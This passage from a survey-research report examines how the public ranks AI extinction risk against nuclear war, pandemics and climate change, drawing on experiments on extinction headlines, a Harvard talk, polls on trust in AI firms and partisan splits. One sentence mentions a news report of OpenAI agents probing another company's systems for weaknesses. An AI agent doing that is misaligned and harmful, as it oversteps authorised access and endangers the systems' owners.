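The opposite seems to have happened in Britain. Between 2016 and early 2022, the share choosing climate change as a likely cause of extinction rose by 11 points. Support for government planning rose for all four threats in the table above, with a six-point rise for climate change. But a poll in 2022 could have missed a temporary fall at the height of the pandemic in 2020, and these questions did not measure worry directly.

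Chapman's 2026 results seem to fit the hypothesis better, because most older fears in the top ten fell just as two about AI entered it. People rated each fear separately, so they could rate one higher without rating another lower. But fear of a relative's death was among those that fell, and it seems unlikely that AI caused that.

An experiment at the University of Zurich found that warnings about extinction from AI did not distract people from AI's present harms. The experiment only tested whether one fear about AI displaces another, so fear of AI might still displace fear of a less closely related risk.

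Rankings cannot show whether people worry less about other threats as they worry more about AI, because when one item rises another must fall, even if people are more worried about all of them. To find out, researchers would need to measure how worried the same people are about each threat over time.

### How much of the order availability explains

Availability is a plausible reason why nuclear war tops YouGov's 2025 American list. People know what a nuclear explosion looks like and what one did to Hiroshima, and wars keep the danger in the news.

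Vivid events explain the lower part of the order less well. Pandemics ranked well behind climate change, although one had killed millions of people within the previous six years. More people chose an asteroid than a volcano or tsunami, although volcanoes and tsunamis have killed many people in living memory and asteroids have not. Respondents seem to have considered whether each threat could kill everyone, as well as how easily they could remember an example.

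Being easy to imagine is not enough to make a risk rank highly either. Films about zombies and alien invasions are about as common as films about hostile machines, yet far fewer people chose zombies or aliens than robots or AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that public fear of AI comes from culture rather than a rational assessment of the danger. If familiar stories were the main cause, we would expect more people to have chosen zombies. More people probably find the AI story believable because they can see real systems improving.

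Availability more easily explains fears about AI's effects on politics and jobs. People have already seen fake images of politicians and heard of companies replacing staff with AI, so they don't need to imagine anything new.

These effects may also influence experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated the severity of AI risks in their own fields, then chose their three greatest concerns from all 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among their concerns but 20th for severity. The researchers suggest that risks outside the experts' own fields may have come to mind more readily, though the experts may also have cared about harms that the severity scale did not capture.

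## Do stories and public warnings move AI up the list?

Headlines and talks about AI causing human extinction can make people see AI as more dangerous, at least for a short time. But most of the studies asked about AI alone, so there is no good evidence that stories or warnings have led people to rank AI above nuclear war, pandemics or climate change.

People hear about AI catastrophe from fiction, the news, and the researchers and executives who build AI systems. These influences are hard to separate because journalists report what these insiders say, and readers may interpret both through films they have seen.

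### Fiction

In the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026), a Minnesota truck driver mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which robots kill people, and said that "people relate to that". But the driver's main concern about AI was losing work to self-driving trucks. So a film can give someone an image of AI catastrophe without making such a catastrophe their greatest fear.

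Experts tend to credit fiction with more influence. Most of those interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than from the real state of the technology. One said that vivid thought experiments in popular books make loss of control easy to talk about, but don't make it the greatest risk. This resembles the availability heuristic, but it is an expert's opinion about the public, not a measurement of what the public thinks. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more cautiously suggests that describing AI as if it had a human mind may make speculative dangers feel vivid, but says researchers still need to test this.

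### Headlines about extinction

The evidence on news stories is better. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes the University of Zurich experiments mentioned in the previous section, which tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

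One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings.

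| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
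| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes a few false positives likely, and the adjusted values correct for this. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

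The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The effect was small but appeared in two separate experiments.

The only sign of distraction is in the second experiment, where ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points. The fall narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the third experiment's figures puts the true change between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a slight distraction is possible but a large one is unlikely.

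People also kept immediate harms first. In the third experiment, they considered existential risks less likely than immediate ones, and about equal in impact.

The capability question has a flaw, though. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might mix likelihood with impact in their answers. They added separate questions to address this, but the extinction headlines had clear effects only on answers to the original question. So the experiments show that headlines can make AI seem more threatening generally, but are weaker evidence about whether headlines change how probable people think each problem is.

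The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines in a single survey. Real coverage lasts for months and comes from outlets that readers trust to different degrees. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or people might get used to the warnings and ignore them.

### What extinction stories might crowd out

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, critics in the *Washington Post* complained that people worried about AI extinction obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how experts discuss risk in public, quotes both pieces.

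*Nature*'s editors were worried about the present harms of AI, and the experiments give some reason to doubt that extinction stories make the public forget those. The critics in the *Post* were worried about other catastrophes, which the published results do not cover. Hoes and Gilardi say they measured how important people found other societal issues, but their article doesn't report the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, argues that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others too. Even if that is right, it doesn't show whether worry about AI reduces worry about nuclear war.

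Attention inside governments and companies could shift even if public opinion does not. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits one version of the distraction argument into two steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype then draws attention away from present harms. Both steps are open to doubt. ChatGPT's success could have caused the investment as well as the fear of extinction, and companies still have commercial reasons to deal with immediate harms that damage their brands. But distraction is still possible among officials and funders, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study.

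Extinction may not be the most effective message about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast AI is improving and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on its governance, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work. They also compared messages about AI only with each other.

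### An evening at Harvard

A public talk gives people much more time with the arguments than a headline does. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

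Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely without interference. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys with answers that could be matched. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

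| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern is plausible, since people who already know an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again. The fall among experts means little because it comes from two people.

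The audience was far from typical. The organisers advertised the event mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list, and everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. About half of the 89 worked outside academia, 13 were retired and only four were undergraduates. Nearly half said they were very familiar with the arguments or called themselves experts. Even before the talk, the audience's median estimate was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, though that survey did not ask the researchers to assume unimpeded development.

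The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk. The audience answered the second survey right after an hour of discussion about extinction, and some may have felt pressure to give a higher number, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey. If unmoved people were more likely to skip the second, the average change would look too large.

Newcomers might be easier to persuade outside Harvard too, and there are many of them. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 53% of American adults said they knew only some things or hardly anything about AI. But people who know little about AI are also less likely to attend a talk about it.

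### The statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Hundreds of AI researchers and business leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The public mostly agreed with it. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters supported the same wording. In another American survey that year, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed, compared with 93% of the matched audience at the Harvard talk before it began and 96% afterwards.

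People's agreement with the statement is weak evidence of where they rank AI. "Alongside" could mean that AI deserves as much attention as nuclear war, or merely that it belongs on the same list, so someone who thinks nuclear war is ten times as dangerous could still agree. Most people can want action on AI while putting another threat first. In April 2023, a month before the statement appeared, Rethink Priorities estimated that only 4% of Americans considered AI the most likely cause of extinction.

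The statement also left out climate change. Critics argued that omitting the threat many people worry about most made the statement look politically slanted, or like an attempt to draw attention away from the climate. The omission can be defended, because climate change is much less likely than nuclear war to kill everyone, and the words "such as" meant the list was not complete. Adding climate change might also have put off conservatives.

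Some evidence suggests that the comparison reduced support for the statement. When researchers asked Americans who disagreed with it to explain why, the most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Many of them named climate change. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% against 28%). About 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet.

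These answers don't show that adding climate change to the statement would have persuaded people. Respondents may have been explaining a view they already held, and some who objected to putting AI beside nuclear war might still support measures to make AI safer. To measure the effect, a pollster would need to show a random half of a sample the statement with climate change and the other half the statement without it.

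### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives". Soon afterwards Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called on leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) describes these events as the background to a new Politico poll.

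The warnings were a natural experiment of sorts, an event that researchers did not arrange but can use to compare opinion before and after. The comparison requires answers to the same question from both periods, which most of the polls taken that month do not provide.

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The poll asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, according to the paraphrase in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

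| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26% |
| Very small or no risk | 22% |

The first three answers add up to 63%, which both articles round to two-thirds. Landymore's headline goes further than the poll, because the largest group in that majority saw only a moderate risk and may not have been terrified. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Donald Trump's. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

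CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, asked about a less extreme danger, that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most Americans worried about this, but they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac's poll at the end of the month found widespread concern about human survival, and even more concern about people using AI to harm others.

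It is tempting to set these figures beside earlier ones, and some of the differences look dramatic.

| Subject | Earlier figure | Later figure | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 27% of registered voters thought it likely, May–June 2026 | 37% of adults saw it as almost certain or a significant risk, September 2026 | No |
| Speed of AI development | 44% said "too quickly", April 2026 | 64% said "too fast", September 2026 | No |
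| AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% concerned, 2023 | 61% concerned, 2026 | Yes |
| AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% concerned, 2023 | 44% concerned, 2026 | Yes |

The 27% comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). A person could easily see a "significant" risk of something they don't consider likely, so the ten-point gap is not evidence that opinion changed over the summer.

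The figures on speed are no better. The 44% is from another Politico poll by Public First, described in Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). The 64% is from the Associated Press poll of 24 to 28 September, which used a probability sample of 2,140 adults, almost all of whom chose "too fast", "about right" or "too slow". Different samples and answer options could account for much of the 20-point gap. An earlier CBS poll, in May, found that most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (CBS News, 2026), but that result can't serve as a baseline for fear of AI acting on its own.

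Only YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a clear before-and-after comparison. The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to dismiss as chance, and the lack of any rise among conservatives suggests it doesn't reflect a general change in how people answer polls. But three years of new AI systems, news coverage and politics separate the two polls, so the rise can't be attributed to warnings from a single month.

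Warnings may persuade people mainly when their own political side takes them seriously. Trump has dismissed fears about AI and extinction, which could help explain why conservatives' concern stayed flat. The data fit this explanation but do not test it, and liberals may have grown more hostile to the technology industry for other reasons.

Opinion was also changing before September. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. Pew's measure of general concern, however, barely changed.

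Other events make it even harder to isolate the effect of the warnings. AI data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections, and on the day The Express Tribune reported the Politico poll, it also ran a story about OpenAI agents that had probed another company's systems for weaknesses. Someone who became worried that week might have been reacting to what AI had done, to what Amodei wrote or to both. There was also no group of Americans whom the news could not reach, to show how opinion would have moved without it.

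### AI's position relative to other threats

AI has gained on some other threats, but the surveys that show this don't show whether stories or warnings caused it. The Munich index shows the clearest rise, but its latest survey took place in November 2025, ten months before the warnings. Ipsos's AI item rose four points between 2025 and 2026, one of the largest rises in that survey, which also suggests that AI gained on other dangers. But American insiders' warnings are only one possible cause, and the question was about a military system.

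The 2026 rise in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys shows that more people put AI among their top three threats, but it doesn't show that AI overtook the threats already there.

Chapman University's latest survey dates from April 2026, five months before the warnings. If next spring's survey lists the same fears, it could show whether fear of AI rose more than fear of world war or biological warfare, but it would not show why.

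Researchers could test whether warnings move AI up the list by giving random groups a warning about AI, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen or climate change, then asking everyone to rank all four. If people have a finite pool of worry, those who read about AI should become less concerned about the other risks. A warning that AI could help terrorists design a virus might instead raise concern about both AI and pathogens without changing their order. No randomised study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison.

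## Does distrust of elites raise or lower concern about AI?

Americans who distrust AI companies tend to be more concerned about AI. People who dismiss warnings about extinction as marketing seem to be a minority. The evidence is correlational, so it can't show that distrust causes the concern. Most of it also covers AI alone, so it is a poor guide to whether distrust changes how people rank AI against other threats.

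Distrust of elites could lower or raise concern about AI. People who distrust AI companies may ignore their warnings, or they may accept that AI is dangerous and doubt that anyone in charge will control it.

### Warnings as a sales pitch

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues for suspicion of AI warnings in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. In Serazio's view, the world's most valuable companies need to appear to be selling its most powerful technology, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. Serazio writes that if AI could end civilisation, it "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". The warnings would therefore help to sell AI to customers and investors even if the people giving them don't intend that.

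Serazio also points out that AI researchers and executives gave very similar warnings in a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Someone who remembers the letter has some reason to discount the new warnings.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had written that the talk of extinction was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a risk can be real and still be good advertising. A reader could agree with Serazio and be just as worried as before. Distrust lowers concern only if people also conclude that a warning is probably false or exaggerated because it is useful to a company.

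Some people also suspect that AI companies are seeking control. Large AI developers can afford to comply with strict rules that might ruin smaller competitors, so a chief executive who asks for regulation may want to keep rivals out. People who believe this could take the companies' warnings about AI as evidence of ambition rather than danger.

If the warnings are advertising, they don't seem to have won over the public, though they might still impress investors. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted the companies to slow down.

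In the Politico poll that Landymore described, which is the best measure of this view, 26% of respondents suspected the warnings were marketing. Some of them may still fear AI for reasons unrelated to what executives say.

### Doubt that anyone will control the danger

Distrust could instead raise concern about AI. Coxon's attack on Anthropic came with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. People who already distrust AI companies may find that warning easier to believe than people who trust them would, because it confirms their view of the companies.

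Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, has similar doubts and wants to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place", including mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). His demand makes sense only if companies would not be careful enough without rules.

Distrust of the people in charge of AI could raise concern about it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two people agree that advanced AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if its developers are careful and a 10% chance if they are careless. One is 90% sure that developers will be careful, so that person's overall estimate is 1.9% (90% of 1% plus 10% of 10%). The other is only 20% sure, which gives 8.2%. The second estimate is more than four times the first only because the second person trusts developers less.

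Distrust of politicians could also raise concern about AI, since the government is supposed to restrain careless companies. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it. They also think AI companies have too much influence over lawmakers. Navigator is a progressive polling group, and some of its data come from closely contested congressional districts rather than the whole country.

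Distrust of elites can lower a person's fear of extinction from AI while raising their general concern about it. Someone could dismiss warnings of extinction as hype and still expect AI companies to be reckless with jobs and privacy. The answer may therefore depend on which concern a pollster asks about.

### How few people trust those in charge

The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 3% had a lot of trust in them.

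At least 47% of adults must both distrust AI leaders and be concerned about human survival, because the two groups make up 73% and 74% of adults (73% plus 74%, minus 100%). That overlap is at least about 64% of the people who distrust AI leaders, so distrust doesn't stop most of them from worrying.

These totals can't show whether distrustful people are more concerned than trusting people, though. If the two answers were unrelated, about 54% of adults would give both, which is also consistent with the published figures.

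The largest survey on trust comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the company between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports how many of them trusted each institution to make decisions about AI.

| Institution | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
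| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Anthropic has an interest in some of these results because it has proposed mandatory independent safety testing, which is likely to appeal to people who trust independent experts more than companies. But the 15% figure reflects badly on Anthropic as well as its competitors, so there is no obvious reason to distrust it.

People also seem to want a government they don't trust to regulate AI. In the same survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, although only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. Perhaps they see a regulator they distrust as better than none. They may also hope that outsiders will check the companies' work. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and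 9% were opposed.

Young Americans distrust two executives who have warned that AI could cause extinction roughly as much as one who has not. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes a survey by CNBC and Generation Lab of Americans aged 18 to 34. More than three-quarters didn't trust Dario Amodei of Anthropic to act responsibly with AI, compared with roughly 70% for both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Amodei and Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Zuckerberg did not. This suggests that the warnings have not earned the signatories much trust, although many respondents may not know who signed. Some may also have said they didn't trust Amodei because they had never heard of him.

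Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes similar distrust of technology executives in European and American surveys.

### Fear of people and fear of machines

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Respondents in Anthropic's study also worried more often about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue".

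These answers fit the idea that distrust of people adds to fear of AI. But the 52% does not measure distrust of elites, because "humans" includes criminals, terrorists and foreign governments as well as American executives and politicians. Respondents also had to pick one answer, so those who chose human misuse did not necessarily consider autonomous AI safe.

### Who sees more risk

Researchers need to compare individual answers to find out whether distrustful people are more concerned about AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) does this with a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The survey is too old to show current levels of trust or concern, but it is still useful for studying how the two are related.

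The measure of perceived risk averaged respondents' agreement with four statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The others were that robots or AI may harm the respondent, other people in the United States or future generations. Agreement was lowest for the extinction statement, averaging 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. It averaged 5.1 for harm to future generations.

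The table shows how trust correlated with these answers and with support for restrictions. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, −1 means one falls as the other rises, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Trust in | Perceived risk | Support for slowing AI | Support for banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | −0.39 | −0.41 | −0.26 |
| AI technologies | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.38 |
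| Government, one question | −0.31 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Government, average of three questions | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

People with less trust in AI companies saw more risk. If distrust mainly led people to dismiss warnings, we would expect the opposite. The relationship is moderate, with differences in trust accounting for about 15% of the variation in perceived risk.

However, part of the link between distrust of AI companies and concern about AI is almost true by definition. One of the three questions about trust in companies was whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. Anyone who answers "no" has come close to saying that AI is dangerous. Concern could also cause distrust, if people decide that AI is dangerous and then lose trust in the companies that build it.

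Distrust of government seems to matter less. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, so a simple correlation between trust in government and perceived risk partly reflects trust in companies. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that among people with the same trust in companies, trust in government had almost no relationship with perceived risk. The correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09, depending on how Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government. Their data give some support to the idea that distrust of AI's makers leads people to fear AI, but little to the idea that distrust of government does.

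Trust in government seemed to affect which AI policies people supported. After adjusting for trust in companies and in the technology, Bullock and colleagues found that people with more trust in government were more supportive of slowing AI down and of banning its most advanced forms. Without the adjustment, trust in government, measured with three questions, had almost no correlation with support for either policy. The strongest supporters of restrictions may therefore be people who trust the government but not the industry.

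Anthropic's survey also found higher trust alongside lower worry. People who used AI every day for both work and personal life, about 6% of Americans, trusted every institution in the survey, including AI companies, more than the general public did. They were also less worried about each of the 20 harms listed. Enthusiasm for new technology could explain both differences, as with Chapman's findings on frequent users, and Anthropic says the lower worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

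### Why AI is less partisan than climate change

In YouGov's August 2025 survey, the party splits on AI and climate change look very different, even though scientists have warned about both. If distrust of elites in general determined what people fear, the two issues might divide Americans along similar lines.

| Likely cause of extinction | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
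| Nuclear war | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Climate change | 56% | 33% | 12% |
| A pandemic | 35% | 24% | 19% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 19% | 22% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Climate change tied for first place among Democrats and came eighth among Republicans. AI came sixth among Democrats and fifth among Republicans. The six-point gap on AI could easily be due to chance, because only 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans took part. Republicans also had more picks left for AI because so few of them chose climate change. The gaps of 44 points on climate change and 16 on pandemics are too large to be due to chance.

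Long-standing political loyalties may do more to explain the partisan gaps on climate change and pandemics than current trust in the government agencies that issue many of the warnings. In 2024, 26% of Republicans had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies, compared with 72% of Democrats, according to AP-NORC (2026). By 2026, with Donald Trump in office, the figures were 49% and 41%. Republican trust had probably started to recover by August 2025, seven months into Trump's term, but the climate gap was still very large.

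Distrust of industry also has different implications for climate change and AI. Oil companies have a commercial reason to play down climate change, so people who distrust them have a reason to believe the warnings. Bullock and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who distrusted industry were more supportive of limits on fossil fuels. AI companies build the technology and also warn about it. A person who distrusts them could reject their warnings or fear their products, and neither reaction is naturally partisan.

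### Signs of a growing party divide

Opinion on AI may have become more partisan since that survey. In a poll of 18 to 21 September, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans doesn't prove that opinion changed, because this question differs from the one about extinction. Better evidence is that the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity has risen 19 points since 2023, while the share among conservatives has stayed flat.

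The divide is much narrower on some other questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey of 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel.

| Opinion, June–July 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over the next ten years | 41% | 36% |
| AI will have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security | 74% | 65% |
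| AI will have a negative effect on jobs | 66% | 50% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the environment | 58% | 37% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% |

The gap was only five points on AI's overall effect, but 21 on the environment and 22 on regulation, two subjects that already divided the parties. Some of the polarisation may therefore come from people applying old disagreements to AI.

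The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found no sign that the parties had moved apart over the previous four months. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, and both changes could be due to chance. Opposition to local data centres rose sharply in both parties.

If Democrats have become more worried about extinction from AI in particular, a repeat of the August 2025 question might show them choosing AI more often than Republicans do. AI could still rank below nuclear war and climate change among Democrats, because 56% of them chose each of those threats and only 12% chose AI.

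### What happened when trust changed

After 2024, Democrats lost trust in federal information and Republicans gained it, which offers a rough test of whether distrust of the government makes people fear AI. If it does, concern about AI should have risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans.

Only half of this seems to have happened. YouGov found that concern rose among liberals, as expected, but concern among conservatives did not fall to match. The starting point also fits poorly, because the two groups were about equally concerned in 2023, even though Republicans probably trusted federal agencies far less than Democrats did. The comparison is crude because liberals and Democrats are not identical groups, and trust in federal information differs from trust in the government to control AI.

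People also distrust different parts of government. In UMass Poll's *Nearly All Americans Believe There is Corruption in the Federal Government* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people, 97% saw at least some corruption. Of four federal institutions, 87% of Democrats ranked the presidency as the most corrupt, compared with 18% of Republicans, who most often put the federal bureaucracy first (44%). A Democrat might fear that the president will let AI companies do as they like, while a Republican might fear that officials will use AI for surveillance or use its dangers as an excuse for more power. A survey that asked only about "trust in government" would record both as distrustful.

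### Changing who gives the warning

Surveys of trust cannot separate these explanations, because people choose whom to trust and whom to listen to. An experiment could separate them by giving everyone the same warning but varying who it comes from. The University of Zurich experiments described in the previous section varied the headlines' topics, so they don't test the effect of the source.

Researchers could show people the same warning about AI, attributed at random to an AI chief executive, a researcher who had resigned, a university scientist or a government agency. If people treat corporate warnings as marketing, the chief executive's version should have the least effect, especially on those who distrust AI companies. But that version might alarm them the most, since a company that admits its own product could kill people seems to be speaking against its interests. To learn how the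 source affects AI's ranking against other risks, the researchers would also need to vary the threat.

It would also help if researchers measured populism (the belief that a corrupt elite works against ordinary people) and belief in conspiracies before participants read a warning. People who think elites invent crises to gain power might dismiss warnings about AI, pandemics and climate change alike. People who think elites secretly plan to harm the public might be more frightened than others of AI surveillance or an engineered virus. Bullock and colleagues included neither belief in their analysis, and party affiliation is a poor substitute because supporters of either party can hold these beliefs.

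## Why do people who fear AI extinction rarely make it their top issue?

Most people who think AI is likely to end humanity still put everyday problems, such as the cost of living, first. Americans treat climate change and nuclear war in much the same way. Many people also seem not to hold firm views about extinction. AI data centres mattered to many voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026, but there is little sign that fear of extinction decided their votes.

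### A quarter of voters

The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both called extinction from AI likely and named AI as a top issue. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These numbers are rough because of rounding, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made people only slightly more likely to treat AI as a top issue. About two-thirds of the voters who named AI did not call extinction likely, so they probably had other harms in mind.

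The poll came before the warnings of September 2026, so it can't show whether they changed anyone's priorities. Election polls from November are more recent, but their questions were different.

### The same gap for climate change and nuclear war

In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters chose from a list the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country.

| Issue | Biggest issue | Biggest or second-biggest |
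|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 29% | 46% |
| Political corruption | 14% | 29% |
| Jobs and the economy | 10% | 23% |
| The state of democracy | 13% | 22% |
| National security | 4% | 8% |
| The environment and climate change | 1% | 6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1% | 4% |

Only slightly more people chose climate change than AI as their top issue, although twice as many Americans had picked climate change as a likely cause of extinction in YouGov's August 2025 poll. The closest option to nuclear war was national security, which 8% chose. Yet nearly half of Americans in YouGov's October 2025 poll expected a nuclear war within ten years. These polls questioned different people, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between fear and priority is at least as wide for nuclear war as for AI.

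AI's low ranking doesn't seem to come from the lists of issues that pollsters offer. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates discuss. The economy came first with 29%, while AI, climate change and nuclear war each drew less than 4%.

In April, 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% thought inflation and the cost of living would be.

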